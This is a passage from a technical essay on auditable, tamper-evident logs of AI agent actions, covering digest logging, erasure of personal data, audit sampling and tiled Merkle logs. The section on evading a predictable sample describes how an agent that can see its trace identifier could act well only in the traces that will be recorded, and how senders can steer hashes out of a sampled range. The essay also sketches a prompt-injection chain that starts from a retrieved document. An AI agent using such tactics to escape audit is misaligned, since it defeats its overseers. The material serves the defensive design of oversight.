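*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) also keeps the inputs and outputs of every action in a session, but leaves them out of each row's hash, which covers only the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. The supplier could change 1,000 parts to 10,000 in a stored row, and the chain would still verify. A hash of the whole archive, stored in the next archive, would catch the change, but *AIVS* makes that hash optional.

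Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and keeps only their hashes. Each tool call produces one record for the call and another for the response, so 10,000 calls a second produce 20,000 entries a second. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires a record to be written before any action that changes something outside the agent, because a record written afterwards can't prove that a policy check came first.

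Mih requires a record for every verdict, including refusals, errors and timeouts, and argues that a log of successes alone can't show that a safeguard ever stopped anything. The record also distinguishes a request that the agent sent from a result that it observed, and a "confirmed" result must include a digest of the actual response. In June the whole record went into the log, but since the August version the log has held only the record's 32-byte digest.

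Emirdag would log only "material" actions, meaning those that transfer value, make or change a contract, touch regulated data, produce a decision that affects someone's rights, or change an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. The record of an action can list the tool calls behind it, with a hash of each input and output, so the log keeps some of the preparatory steps. Emirdag also advises treating any action with externally visible consequences as material, which makes the category much broader than the five types above.

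*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) has the narrowest scope. The log has to accept only lifecycle events, such as an agent's creation, suspension and revocation. It could show that an agent was authorised on a given day, but not what the agent did.

| Draft | Version and expiry date | Actions logged | Content of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | 00, 29 August 2026 | Every message and tool call | Full content |
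| Stone | 00, September 2026 at the latest | Every action in a session | Full content, but the hash omits inputs and outputs |
| Sharif | 01, 19 February 2027 | Every tool call, response, decision and delegation | Record with unsalted hashes |
| Mih | 04, 1 March 2027 | Every verdict, including refusals | Digest of the record |
| Emirdag | 00, 15 October 2026 | Material actions | Signed record with hashes |
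| Hood | 02, 27 November 2026 | Creation, suspension and similar events | Full signed statement |

Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors replace them, and four of these versions had passed that limit by early December 2026.

A log of only material actions would be shorter, but the operator decides which actions are material. Emirdag's sequence numbers count only the actions the operator chose to record, so an omission leaves no gap in the numbering. Such a log could also miss many of the failed attempts that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Where storage is the concern, logging a digest of every action seems safer than logging full records of a selected few.

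### When the payload is missing

The main objection to digests is that they prove little without their payloads. If the supplier loses the order, or claims to have lost it, the log proves only that the supplier recorded something at that position. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists this among its own limits, and publishing the digest on a blockchain doesn't help. The log also doesn't show whether the supplier really lost the order or is refusing to disclose it.

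For inter-agent calls, the best remedy is for both companies to keep the payload. In Mih's proposed exchange, the manufacturer signs its request before the supplier acts. The supplier then signs a statement of what it did, with a reference to the request, and each side acknowledges the other's statement. Each company then has proof of the other's part. If the supplier later withholds the order, the manufacturer can produce its own copy and the supplier's signature. If the digests are salted, the salt must be sent with the message so that the manufacturer can recompute the supplier's digest. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, also propose spreading the creation of audit records across the parties.

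A company can still abandon the exchange halfway, for example by doing the work and never signing for it. Mih proposes that the other side log its half before a deadline, marked as a timeout. This entry shows that one side alleged a failure to respond, but it can't recover a result that only the silent company saw. The exchange also doesn't help with actions inside one company, where no second party has a copy.

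For those, the operator could place the payloads in escrow with an independent party. Emirdag already requires an independent custodian for the records, but the records contain only hashes of the inputs and outputs, so the custodian couldn't replace a lost payload. The escrow would have to hold the encrypted payloads, with a rule about who can obtain the keys. An auditor could also request randomly chosen payloads to find missing ones before a dispute.

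These arrangements must also meet legal retention requirements. Birkholz and colleagues list minimum periods of six months under the EU's AI Act and 12 months under the payment card industry's standard. US federal cloud services must keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months for agent records. If a rule requires auditors to be able to inspect an agent's inputs, the operator must keep the payloads and salts for as long as the digests. At 10,000 calls a second, one year of payloads and salts takes up about 2.5 petabytes before compression.

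### Deleting personal data

Privacy law, however, is a reason to log less. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some cases require a company to erase their data, but removing an entry from a Merkle tree changes its root. Mih therefore treats anything logged as permanent and advises operators to log only the fields on an approved list. Emirdag's draft has no mechanism for erasure.

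Sharif replaces a deleted record with a tombstone that keeps the record's identifier, time and original hash, and the reason for the deletion. Readers can use the original hash to check the rest of the chain. But Sharif also recommends keeping an unsalted hash of the erased content if the record had one. If the content was a short message or an account number, someone could use that hash to recover it by guessing.

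Alternatively, the operator can encrypt each payload with a separate key and destroy that key when a person asks for erasure. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups and escrow, without changing the log. The operator must also destroy the salt, or someone could still use the remaining digest to confirm a guess at the payload. If the salt is stored inside the encrypted payload, destroying the key makes both unreadable.

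In the key system that *Agent Flight Recorder* describes, deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the operator still has the batch key, because the operator can use it to regenerate the event's key. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore says that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, the operator would also have to destroy the master secret, which can regenerate the batch key, after saving or replacing the keys for everything else. Giving each event an independent random key avoids this but takes 32 bytes of storage per event, or about 28 GB a day at 10,000 calls a second.

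It is unsettled whether destroying the key counts as erasure under the GDPR. The researchers say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata still points to a person. Destroying the key also works only if nobody else has kept a readable copy. When two companies each keep the payload to protect themselves from the other, both have to delete it, and either may have a legal reason to refuse. An operator could also use a privacy request as a pretext for destroying evidence. Sharif's tombstones at least record the date of the deletion and the stated reason, and the operator of a Merkle log can do the same by adding a new entry that identifies the deleted event.

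## Logging or opening only a sample of actions

Digests shrink the log, but someone still has to store and read the full events. Operators can cut that work by sampling in two very different ways. An operator can record only some events, say one call in a hundred, and discard the rest, or it can log a salted digest of every event and let auditors open only some of the payloads.

Recording only 1% of events cuts log entries and payload storage by 99%. At 10,000 calls a second, the log takes 100 entries a second, and the payload store grows by 69 GB a day instead of 6.9 TB. But nobody can recover an unrecorded event that later turns out to matter.

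Committing to every event but opening only 1% reduces the amount of review, but not the amount of logging. The log still takes 10,000 entries a second, and the operator has to keep every payload at least until the auditors have chosen which events to open. At about 2,000 tokens per event, an AI model would process 1.7 trillion tokens a day to review every event, or 17 billion to review 1% of them. The unopened events remain available as evidence for as long as the operator keeps their payloads.

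### What a sample catches

Suppose that an agent takes k bad actions, and that the sample includes each action independently with probability p. The chance of missing one bad action is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^k. So:

```
chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Bad actions (k) | 0.01% sampled | 1% sampled | 10% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
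| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 299 | 2.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Even a tiny sample can catch a fault that recurs often enough. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl and Thompson, 2024), Thompson reported that Chrome had found certificates missing from the public logs at a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000. A popular website presents the same certificate to many visitors, and at that rate about 30,000 appearances give a 95% chance of detection. But a wrong payment or a deleted database usually happens once, so a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

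A sampled action also doesn't show what led to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* argues that with agents the unit of harm is a sequence: what the agent retrieved, which policy check ran, who approved the action and where the command ran. A 1% sample of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would have held about 176 of them, almost certainly enough to reveal the break-in. But two consecutive actions have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being sampled, so the sample would have held about two such pairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's actions to remain reconstructible across the whole chain, which a log of scattered actions can't provide. If the operator has committed to every event, an auditor can use the 176 actions as starting points and demand the events around each one.

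A sample is more useful for disproving a claim than for proving it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) considers a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. If the log of approvals is complete, one email without an approval disproves this, but supporting the claim takes evidence about every email. An auditor who opens 299 randomly chosen emails and finds an approval for each can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the emails lacked one.

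### How tracing systems choose what to keep

Software companies already sample heavily when they monitor their own systems. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for such monitoring, a trace is the record of one request's path through many services, and a span is one step in that path. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two times at which a system can decide what to keep.

In head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when it starts, before the outcome of the request is known. This is simple and uses few resources, but it can't guarantee that traces with errors are kept. In tail sampling, the system waits until the trace has ended and can then keep every trace that contains an error or took too long. It has to hold all the data until then, which according to OpenTelemetry can require dozens or even hundreds of machines. An agent's task can last for hours, so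 the wait would be much longer than for an ordinary web request. Harmful actions also don't always produce errors, since a payment to the wrong account, for example, normally returns a success message.

Keeping whole traces preserves the sequence of actions, but k in the formula then counts bad traces, however many actions each contains. If the entire Hugging Face intrusion had been a single trace, a 1% head sample would have had a 1% chance of keeping all of it and a 99% chance of keeping nothing.

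When a trace crosses from one company to another, both need to keep the same calls. If the manufacturer and the supplier each chose 1% independently, both records would survive for only one call in 10,000. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies a way for them to agree without exchanging further messages. A random 56-bit number, R, travels with the request, either as the last seven bytes of the trace's identifier or as a separate value. Each company converts its own sampling rate, p, into a threshold, T:

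```
T = (1 − p) × 2^56
keep the trace if R ≥ T
```

This works as if every trace had a number from 0 to 99. A manufacturer that samples 1% keeps only traces numbered 99, and a supplier that samples 5% keeps those numbered 95 to 99. The supplier therefore has a record of every call the manufacturer kept.

Engineers use such samples mostly to measure how a system behaves overall. OpenTelemetry notes that a sample of 1% or less often represents a high-volume system very accurately, but it advises against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data and the operator can't move the unsampled data to cheap storage. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends recording every language model and agent call instead of sampling them.

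### Evading a predictable sample

Anyone who knows R and T before making a call also knows whether the call will be recorded. OpenTelemetry's specification lets the company that starts a trace set R. At a 1% sampling rate, 99 out of 100 random identifiers fall below the threshold and go unrecorded, so a dishonest operator can find such an identifier on the first or second try. An agent that can see its own trace identifier could behave well in the traces its operator will keep and make harmful calls only in the others.

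Network engineers encountered the same problem with internet traffic, where providers inspect a sample of packets for billing or to detect attacks. *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling* (Goldberg and Rexford, 2007) showed that several common sampling methods fail against a sender who wants to avoid inspection. If the provider samples at regular intervals, the sender can space its packets by the same interval. If the sender starts at a random time and the provider samples 1% of packets, the sender has a 99% chance of avoiding the sample entirely.

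A sender can usually evade a sampler that hashes each packet and keeps those whose hashes fall in a secret range. The sender picks a range of the same size at random and varies each packet until its hash lands there. At a 2% sampling rate, this rarely takes more than 228 tries per packet, and there is a 96% chance that the two ranges don't overlap, in which case every packet goes unsampled. An agent could do the same by changing the spacing or a comment in a command. Zseby and colleagues (2009) add in *Techniques for IP Packet Selection* that senders can learn what the sampler has selected before from their bills, or from which of their machines get blocked.

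Both works recommend a strong hash function with a secret key that the provider changes from time to time. That stops outsiders, but an operator that samples its own agents' actions holds the key. In *Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements*, Argyraki, Maniatis and Singla (2010) studied this harder case, in which internet providers report on their own performance. A provider that knows which packets will be sampled can give them priority, and neighbouring providers have a reason to collude because the biased sample makes both look better.

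One solution is to choose the sample after the provider has forwarded the packets, so that it can't treat the selected ones better. Each router holds a short record of every packet for about ten milliseconds, and the content of a later packet then determines which records the router keeps. But the sender of that later packet still influences the choice, and in a dispute between two companies, neither should be able to do so.

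### Committing first and drawing afterwards

Election auditors face a similar problem when they check a sample of paper ballots against the reported count. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten (2008), in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, explain that officials should generate the random seed, the number from which a computer derives the sample, only after they have irrevocably committed to all the results. Anyone who can still change a result after seeing the seed can cheat exactly where nobody will look. Applied to agents' actions, the procedure would be:

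1. Each operator logs a salted digest of every event and keeps the payload and salt.
2. The log's operator signs a checkpoint, and an outside party stores a copy. This fixes the number of entries and the position of each one.
3. At a time agreed in advance, after the checkpoint, a public source publishes a random value that no party to the log controls.
4. Anyone can put this value into an agreed pseudorandom number generator and get the same list of positions.
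5. The auditor demands the payloads and salts for those positions by a deadline and checks them against the log.
6. If a payload is missing, the auditor counts it as a failure and does not draw a replacement. Otherwise the operator could "lose" the incriminating ones.
7. If a payload looks suspicious, the auditor demands the rest of that session.

Colorado already uses public randomness of this kind to audit elections. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) explains that the state rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed, which open-source software used to select ballots in each county. Calandrino and colleagues think that a skilled cheat could rig such a roll while people watch. They would have several participants roll dice in private and combine their numbers, so that one honest participant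 is enough to make the result unpredictable.

A log that needs a new sample every hour needs random values more often than public meetings can practically supply them. drand, a service run by a voluntary group called the League of Entropy, publishes random values at fixed intervals. Each value comes from a signature that several members produce jointly. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that members can't predict or bias the value unless at least a set number of them collude.

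The number of payloads to open doesn't depend on the size of the log. If an operator has lost or altered 1% of its payloads, opening 299 at random has a 95% chance of exposing this, whether the log holds a million entries or 864 million (one day's entries at 10,000 calls a second). The 299 payloads come to about 2.4 MB. However, if the larger log contains a single harmful action, a sample this small has only about a one in 2.9 million chance of including it.

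The operator might also delete the unopened payloads after the draw. Keeping only 30 days of events takes 207 TB at this rate, but the operator then loses most of its evidence, and retention rules may forbid this deletion.

The draw also cannot select an action that nobody logged. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, writes the record. Zhao cites a test from the same research in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

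When agents from two companies call each other, each company can log its own side. An auditor can draw entries from the manufacturer's log and ask the supplier for the matching ones, then do the same in the other direction. If the supplier left out 299 calls that the manufacturer logged, a 1% sample of the manufacturer's log has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If both companies left a call out, neither log can reveal it.

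### Choosing by risk

An auditor who samples uniformly is as likely to open a given file read as a given payment. The auditor could instead open every payment, deletion and delegation to another agent, and only a few of the reads. The table shows how this might work at 10,000 calls a second. The rates and the split are assumptions, except for the share of reads and searches, which made up about half of the calls in the Copilot data.

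| Kind of action | Calls per second | Share opened | Payloads opened per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, deletions and delegations | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Other commands and changes | 4,900 | 10% | 490 |
| Reads and searches | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6.4% | 640 |

A single wrong payment now always gets reviewed, though reviewers have to read about six times as much as they would with a uniform 1% sample. But this depends on classifying the action correctly beforehand, and the tool's name is often not enough to do that. Shell commands made up 47% of the few real events that *Agent Flight Recorder* replayed, and the same shell tool can list a folder or delete a database. A classifier has to interpret the command itself, and an agent can get around that by putting the deletion in a script with a harmless name and running it.

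Reads can matter as much as the actions that follow them. In one scenario in *Agent Flight Recorder*, an agent retrieves a document that contains a malicious instruction, and the instruction passes through several steps before it triggers a harmful call. The auditor would see the harmful call, but its cause is in a read that had only a 1% chance of being opened. The auditor can still trace the call back to that read if the operator has logged everything and the auditor uses risk only to choose what to open first.

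Auditors can also check the classification if the log holds records with a visible category rather than bare digests. The operator has to log the category before the draw, and the auditor then opens random entries from the low-risk group. If 299 of them are all correctly labelled, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group are wrong. At 5,000 reads a second, that allows for almost 50 mislabelled actions a second, so the check discourages routine mislabelling but could easily miss one disguised deletion.

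It is safer if the agent's operator doesn't assign the category. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a gateway that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own record. The gateway's operator could set the category based on where each request goes. For example, they could classify every transfer request to a bank's payment service as a payment, even if the agent's operator called it something else.

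## Storing and serving the log as tiles

Readers of any log have to fetch its entries and check them against a checkpoint. Tiled logs, which have largely replaced the first certificate logs, let readers do both with static files instead of asking a server for proofs.

### Cutting the tree into files

A tile is a file of up to 256 neighbouring hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. At 32 bytes per hash, a full tile is 8 KiB. The tiles at level 0 hold the hashes of the log entries. Hashing a full tile's 256 values in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on for eight rounds produces a single hash that covers the whole tile. The operator stores that hash in a tile at level 1, where each hash covers 256 entries. At level 2 each hash covers 65,536 entries, and at level 3 about 16.8 million.

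The operator doesn't store the seven rows in between, because anyone can recompute them from the row below. Cox calculates that this cuts hash storage by almost half. The tree then needs just over one hash per entry instead of just under two, so an entry that is only a digest takes up about 64 bytes in the log rather than 96.

The entries have their own files. Each file holds the 256 entries whose hashes are in the level 0 tile with the same number. A file is about 8 KB if the entries are bare digests, 128 KB if they are 500-byte records, and 2 MB if they are full 8 KB events.

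Under C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, the specification for tiled certificate logs, readers can work out each file's path from the tile's level and number. The specification splits the number into groups of three digits and puts an x before every group except the last, so no folder has to hold millions of files.

```
checkpoint                    signed size and root hash
tile/0/x001/x234/067          level 0 tile number 1,234,067
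tile/data/x001/x234/067       the 256 entries it covers
tile/0/x001/x234/068.p/112    partial tile with 112 hashes
```

The last tile at each level is usually partial, because a log's size is rarely a multiple of 256. In C2SP's example, a log of 70,000 entries has 273 full tiles at level 0 and a partial tile with 112 hashes. Level 1 has one full tile and a partial tile with 17 hashes, and level 2 has a partial tile with a single hash. The operator must publish the partial tiles for every size at which it signs a checkpoint, but may delete them once the full tile exists. Readers who request a deleted partial tile fetch the full tile instead.

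A partial tile's name includes its width, so a tile with 112 hashes and a later version with 180 are different files. If they shared a name, Cox points out, a cache could give a reader the old, shorter version.

A full tile never changes, because new entries go only on the right-hand side of the tree and the operator adds a hash to a tile only when the part of the tree below it is complete. *tiles* (2026), the documentation for a component of Let's Encrypt's certificate-issuing software, lists this among the rules the software must always follow. Caches can therefore keep full tiles indefinitely. The checkpoint is the only file the operator overwrites, and C2SP recommends caching it for no more than a few seconds.

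This works only if the operator's software never publishes a tile it might later have to change. The discussion under Valsorda's *Static CT API v1.0.0-rc.1 and Sunlight v0.3.1* (2024) describes a log that did. Adit Sachde's small log wrote a full entry file, then ran out of memory and crashed before signing a checkpoint that covered it. A reader had already fetched the file, so a cache kept a copy. After the restart, the log wrote different entries under the same name, but the cache kept serving the old ones. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor, noticed that the old entries didn't match the hashes in the level 0 tile. The wrong copy couldn't pass as genuine, but it prevented readers from verifying those 256 entries. Valsorda replied that early versions of his own log software had the same weakness, and that it now prevents this by committing new entries in two steps.

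### Finding one entry among 33 billion

Valsorda (*The Sunlight CT log*, 2023) planned for a log that takes 2,100 certificates a second for six months, or about 33 billion entries. An agent log recording 10,000 calls a second would reach that size in 38 days.

Suppose a reader wants to check entry 12,345,678,901 in a log of exactly 33 billion entries. The reader divides the entry's number by 256. The quotient is the number of the entry's level 0 tile, and the remainder is its position in that tile, counting from zero. Dividing the tile's number by 256 gives the tile and position at level 1 in the same way, and so on up the tree.

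| Level | File | Position in the tile | Entries covered by each hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tile/0/x048/x225/308 | 53 | 1 |
| 1 | tile/1/x188/380 | 28 | 256 |
| 2 | tile/2/735 | 220 | 65,536 |
| 3 | tile/3/002 | 223 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | tile/4/000.p/7 | 2 | 4.3 billion |

The level 4 tile has only seven hashes because 33 billion entries contain seven complete blocks of 4.3 billion. The five files come to 33 kB, and Valsorda's upper limit for five full tiles is about 40 kB. The reader knows all the names in advance and can fetch the files at the same time, then check them from the bottom up:

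1. Hash the entry and compare the result with the hash at position 53 of the level 0 tile.
2. Reduce that tile to a single hash and compare it with position 28 of the level 1 tile.
3. Do the same at each level up to level 4.
4. Combine the seven hashes at level 4 with a hash of the remaining 2.9 billion entries, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The last step also needs the partial tiles on the right-hand edge of the tree, which Valsorda's figure does not include. At this size, they add three tiles and bring the total to about 47 kB. Readers who follow the log usually have these tiles already and can reuse them for every other entry under the same checkpoint.

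A proof built by a server would contain 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes. A reader with no cached tiles downloads about 40 times as much from a tiled log, but the operator doesn't have to compute anything for each request. Readers also share most of the upper tiles, since there is only one at level 4 and eight at level 3.

A log of one million entries has 3,907 tiles at level 0, 16 at level 1 and one at level 2. These 3,924 tiles take up 32 MB, and another 3,907 files hold the entries. The path from an entry to the top passes through three tiles, which total about 17 kB. The log of 33 billion entries has about 129 million tiles, which take up just over 1 TB.

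### Two specifications

C2SP, an open project for cryptography specifications, publishes two specifications that use the tile layout. The Static CT API is only for certificates. It replaces the interface for reading but keeps the submission interface from 2013, so certificate authorities and browsers don't have to change anything. The other specification, tlog-tiles, works for entries of any kind, and applications that use it provide their own way to submit them.

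The two specifications differ mainly in their entry files. In tlog-tiles, the length of each entry comes before the entry itself, so general-purpose software can list and hash the entries without understanding them. Certificate logs also have to store some data that the 2013 design left out of the tree, an omission that *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) calls a mistake in hindsight. The Static CT API stores that data next to the entry because the two share most of their bytes and compress well together. Valsorda and his colleagues considered supporting data outside the tree in tlog-tiles too, but decided against it to avoid encouraging a dangerous design. For agent records, such a design could let an operator change a tool's inputs without affecting the hash, as in Stone's *AIVS*.

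### The entry's number in the receipt

A reader needs an entry's number to find the right tiles. Under the old interface, a reader could send the entry's hash, and the server would look up the number in a database. Static files don't support this lookup, so a tiled log gives the submitter the number as soon as it accepts the entry.

The Static CT API puts the number in the signed receipt, in a field that earlier logs had left empty. Documentation from Let's Encrypt shows a receipt from one of its logs in which this field reads `AAAFABSjxQU=`. This text stands for eight bytes:

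```
00        type of field: entry number
00 05     length of the number: 5 bytes
00 14 A3 C5 05   = 346,277,125
```

Dividing by 256 gives file number 1,352,645 and position 5, so the certificate is the sixth entry in `tile/data/x001/x352/645`.

A log must order submissions before it can number them, which is one reason for the wait of about a second. The number alone doesn't prove that the entry is in the tree. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) explains that a log could assign the number first and publish the entry later, and that caches can add further delay. This is why Chrome allows a merge delay of up to a minute instead of zero. But the log's signature covers the number, so if a later checkpoint commits to a different entry at that position, the submitter can prove that the log broke its promise.

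The five-byte number limits a log to 1.1 trillion entries. A log would reach that limit in three and a half years at 10,000 calls a second, or in less than 13 days at a million a second. At the higher rate, the log would need a longer number, or its operator would have to start a new log regularly. Certificate log operators already split their logs by certificate expiry date.

### From Go's checksum database to the web

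Tiles were in use for years before certificate logs adopted them. Cox described them in 2019, comparing them to the squares Google Maps uses to divide the globe. One early use was the checksum database for the programming language Go, which he developed with Valsorda. It is a public log that lets programmers check that they have all received the same version of a package. transparency.dev lists two other early uses, for ArmoryDrive firmware and the software on Google's Pixel phones. Trillian, the software behind many of the old certificate logs, also stored its hashes in tiles internally, but it built proofs from them instead of letting readers download the tiles.

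Valsorda and Let's Encrypt released Sunlight, the first tiled log software for certificates, in March 2024. Within four days Ayer found that at least ten of the new logs had signed the wrong root hash for an empty tree. The old logs had returned each certificate with the chain of certificates used to verify it, so that a monitor could tell which authority to blame for a forgery. Sunlight initially required each monitor to reconstruct the chain, and Ayer then warned that two monitors might reconstruct it differently. Valsorda at first preferred stricter rules for reconstructing chains but later accepted Ayer's solution, in which each entry lists the hashes of the certificates in its chain and the log stores each of those certificates once, in a separate file.

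Let's Encrypt tested the design for a year by submitting all its own certificates to three Sunlight logs. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin) reports that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each log. In March 2025, Chrome began accepting receipts from tiled logs, provided each certificate also had one from an old-style log. *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) reported at the end of May that only one operator had applied. By November, Chrome had accepted tiled logs from three operators, who used two different programs, and more were on the way.

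In December, McPherrin (2025) announced in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that Let's Encrypt would stop adding to its old log. The Internet Archive now has copies of other retired logs, and Boneff (2026), in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, told readers to use those because Google was closing its own mirrors. The specification has hardly changed since. According to Ayer (2026), in *static-ct-api v1.1.0*, the March 2026 version merely allows logs to reject submissions that use a type of certificate authorities can no longer use. Old-style logs still exist, and DeBlasio promised in 2025 that Chrome would accept new ones through at least 2026.

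Rekor, the public log of the software-signing project Sigstore, is a closer model for agent records because its entries aren't website certificates. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a tile-based version whose log opened in October 2025. The submitter waits a few seconds and receives a complete inclusion proof instead of a promise of inclusion. Sigstore advises users to save this proof with the signed file so they don't have to download tiles to rebuild it later. The new version no longer offers lookup by hash or a search index. It also doesn't store the signed statements about software, so users have to keep those themselves. According to NVIDIA's instructions for using Rekor, each year gets a new log and the old ones remain available as static files.

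### Objections to the design

MerkleMap, a certificate search service, refused to support the new logs. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* objects that tiled logs can't find a proof by hash, which it calls the most fundamental operation of Certificate Transparency. Valsorda replies that the number in the receipt replaces this lookup, and that most users of the reading interface need the whole log anyway. Anyone who wants the old interface can keep a table matching hashes to numbers and answer requests from the tiles. Ayer wrote such a program, Sunglasses, and found it very straightforward.

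The objection still applies to someone who has an entry but has lost its number. That person would have to search the level 0 tiles, which total about 1 TB in a log of 33 billion entries. Knowing roughly when the entry was logged narrows the search considerably, because dated checkpoints from before and after that time show which tiles to search. At 10,000 calls a second, one minute's entries fill about 19 MB of level 0 tiles. Storing the number with the event is much easier than searching for it later.

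MerkleMap also complains that readers who want a range of entries have to download several files and assemble the range themselves. This moves work from one operator to many readers, and every monitor had to adapt its software. McPherrin warned that monitors that didn't adapt would see only part of what authorities were issuing. But the work is modest, and several monitors, including crt.sh, Censys and Cloudflare's, had adapted by November 2024, before any browser accepted the logs.

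Let's Encrypt gave a bill of nearly a million dollars as a reason for the change. MerkleMap doubts that figure, because it estimates that storing 20 TB in an Amazon database costs $27,600 a year and that the whole database system shouldn't cost more than $200,000. Aas attributes much of the expense to the large database machines needed to handle reads, which the storage price leaves out, but he doesn't break down the bill. The dispute is unresolved, but it doesn't affect the case for files that any cache can serve.

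The last objection, which is largely true, is that the design became a standard because of Chrome's market position rather than through a standards body such as the IETF. The discussion took place on a public mailing list, and Ayer's criticism shows that outsiders could change the result, but no independent body had to approve the design. The IETF is now working on a related design, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for certificates that depend on a log kept by the issuing authority. Let's Encrypt's software for these logs uses the tlog-tiles layout.

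MerkleMap refuses to monitor any log that runs Sunlight, partly because Sunlight would accept 32 zero bytes as the secret it derives its signing key from. This criticism applies only to Sunlight, and operators can use other log software.

### What changes for agent records

Hash tiles work unchanged for agent records, but entry files were designed for certificates, which are public. An entry file holds 256 neighbouring entries, and in a shared log each could come from a different company. If the entries were full events, an auditor with permission to read the supplier's order would also receive the other 255 events in the file. Access control per file would work only if the log belonged to a single company, and even then an auditor who needed one 8 KB event would have to download 2 MB.

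If the hash tiles are public, a competitor could test guesses about entries even without access to the entry files, because the level 0 tiles contain a hash of every entry. Adding a secret salt before hashing prevents this. A shared log should therefore hold salted digests and keep the events in a payload store, where the operator can control access to each event separately.

Permanent caching is another reason to keep the events out of the log. It makes tiles easy to serve, but the operator can't recall a file once other people have copies, even if an entry in it contains personal data.

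Valsorda found that compression reduces files of certificates by 60–70%. Salted digests don't compress because they look like random data, but at 32 bytes each they are still much smaller than compressed events.

A certificate log also receives repeated submissions of the same certificate. Sunlight keeps a table of the certificates it has already logged, so it can return the old number instead of adding a second entry. For 33 billion entries, this table takes up about 1 TB. An agent log doesn't need a permanent table, because agent events are mostly unique and a new salt gives even identical events different digests. It only needs to keep a record of recent submissions, in case a company sends the same digest again because the first reply got lost.

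Thousands of an agent's events may include the same instructions and tool descriptions. The operator could save each of these texts once in the payload store and put only its hash in the events, as certificate logs using the Static CT API do with the certificates of issuing authorities. Each text must then stay available for as long as any event refers to it.

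## Batching many entries under one signed checkpoint

Reading a tiled log takes few resources, but its operator still has to write the tiles and sign a new checkpoint whenever the tree grows. At 10,000 calls a second, doing this after every entry would leave a tenth of a millisecond each time. Operators therefore collect entries for a short time, called the batch interval, then add them to the tree together and sign one checkpoint.

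### How Sunlight writes a batch

Valsorda's design document for Sunlight describes the process. Sunlight runs on a single server, which keeps the right-hand edge of the tree in memory. That edge is all the server needs to add entries and compute a new root. It stores the tiles and the current checkpoint in public storage, and a second copy of the checkpoint in a small private database.

1. Sunlight checks each submission, puts it in a pool in memory and keeps the submitter waiting.
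2. Once a second, it sets the pool aside and starts an empty one for new arrivals.
3. It turns the pooled entries into tiles and writes them to the public storage.
4. It signs a checkpoint that covers the new tiles and writes it to the database by compare-and-swap. This means that the database accepts the new checkpoint only if it still holds the one Sunlight expects to replace.
5. It copies the checkpoint to the public storage, where readers can see it.
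6. It sends each submitter a signed receipt with the entry's number.

When Valsorda announced Sunlight, submitters waited about 700 milliseconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. If the server falls behind, the pool fills up and Sunlight rejects further submissions with a request to try again later. It rejects them before promising to include them, which prevents a backlog like the one at Google's Aviator log.

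The order of the steps determines what a crash leaves behind.

| Last completed step | What the crash leaves behind | What happens after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling (1–2) | Nothing, because the pool was only in memory | Submitters have no receipt and send their entries again |
| Writing tiles (3) | Tiles that no checkpoint covers | Sunlight continues from the previous checkpoint, and submitters send their entries again |
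| Database write (4) | A new checkpoint in the database and an older one in public storage | Sunlight continues from the newer one, which already covers the entries |
| Publication (5) | A complete batch for which nobody has a receipt | Sunlight continues as normal |

In the last two cases, submitters who retry may log the same entry twice. This wastes a little space, and a monitor that counts an agent's actions has to recognise the repeated digest. But no crash leaves a submitter with a receipt for an entry that isn't in the tree, as long as the public storage keeps every tile it has confirmed.

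The design document treats the stray tiles after step 3 as harmless because no checkpoint covers them. But a cache can keep such a tile and serve it in place of the real one, as later happened with Sachde's log. Let's Encrypt's newer software, documented in *tiles*, first writes new tiles to a separate location named after the tree's size and root hash, so they can't collide with published ones. It also works on a copy of the tree's edge, so an error partway through leaves the original intact.

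### Why the tree does not fork

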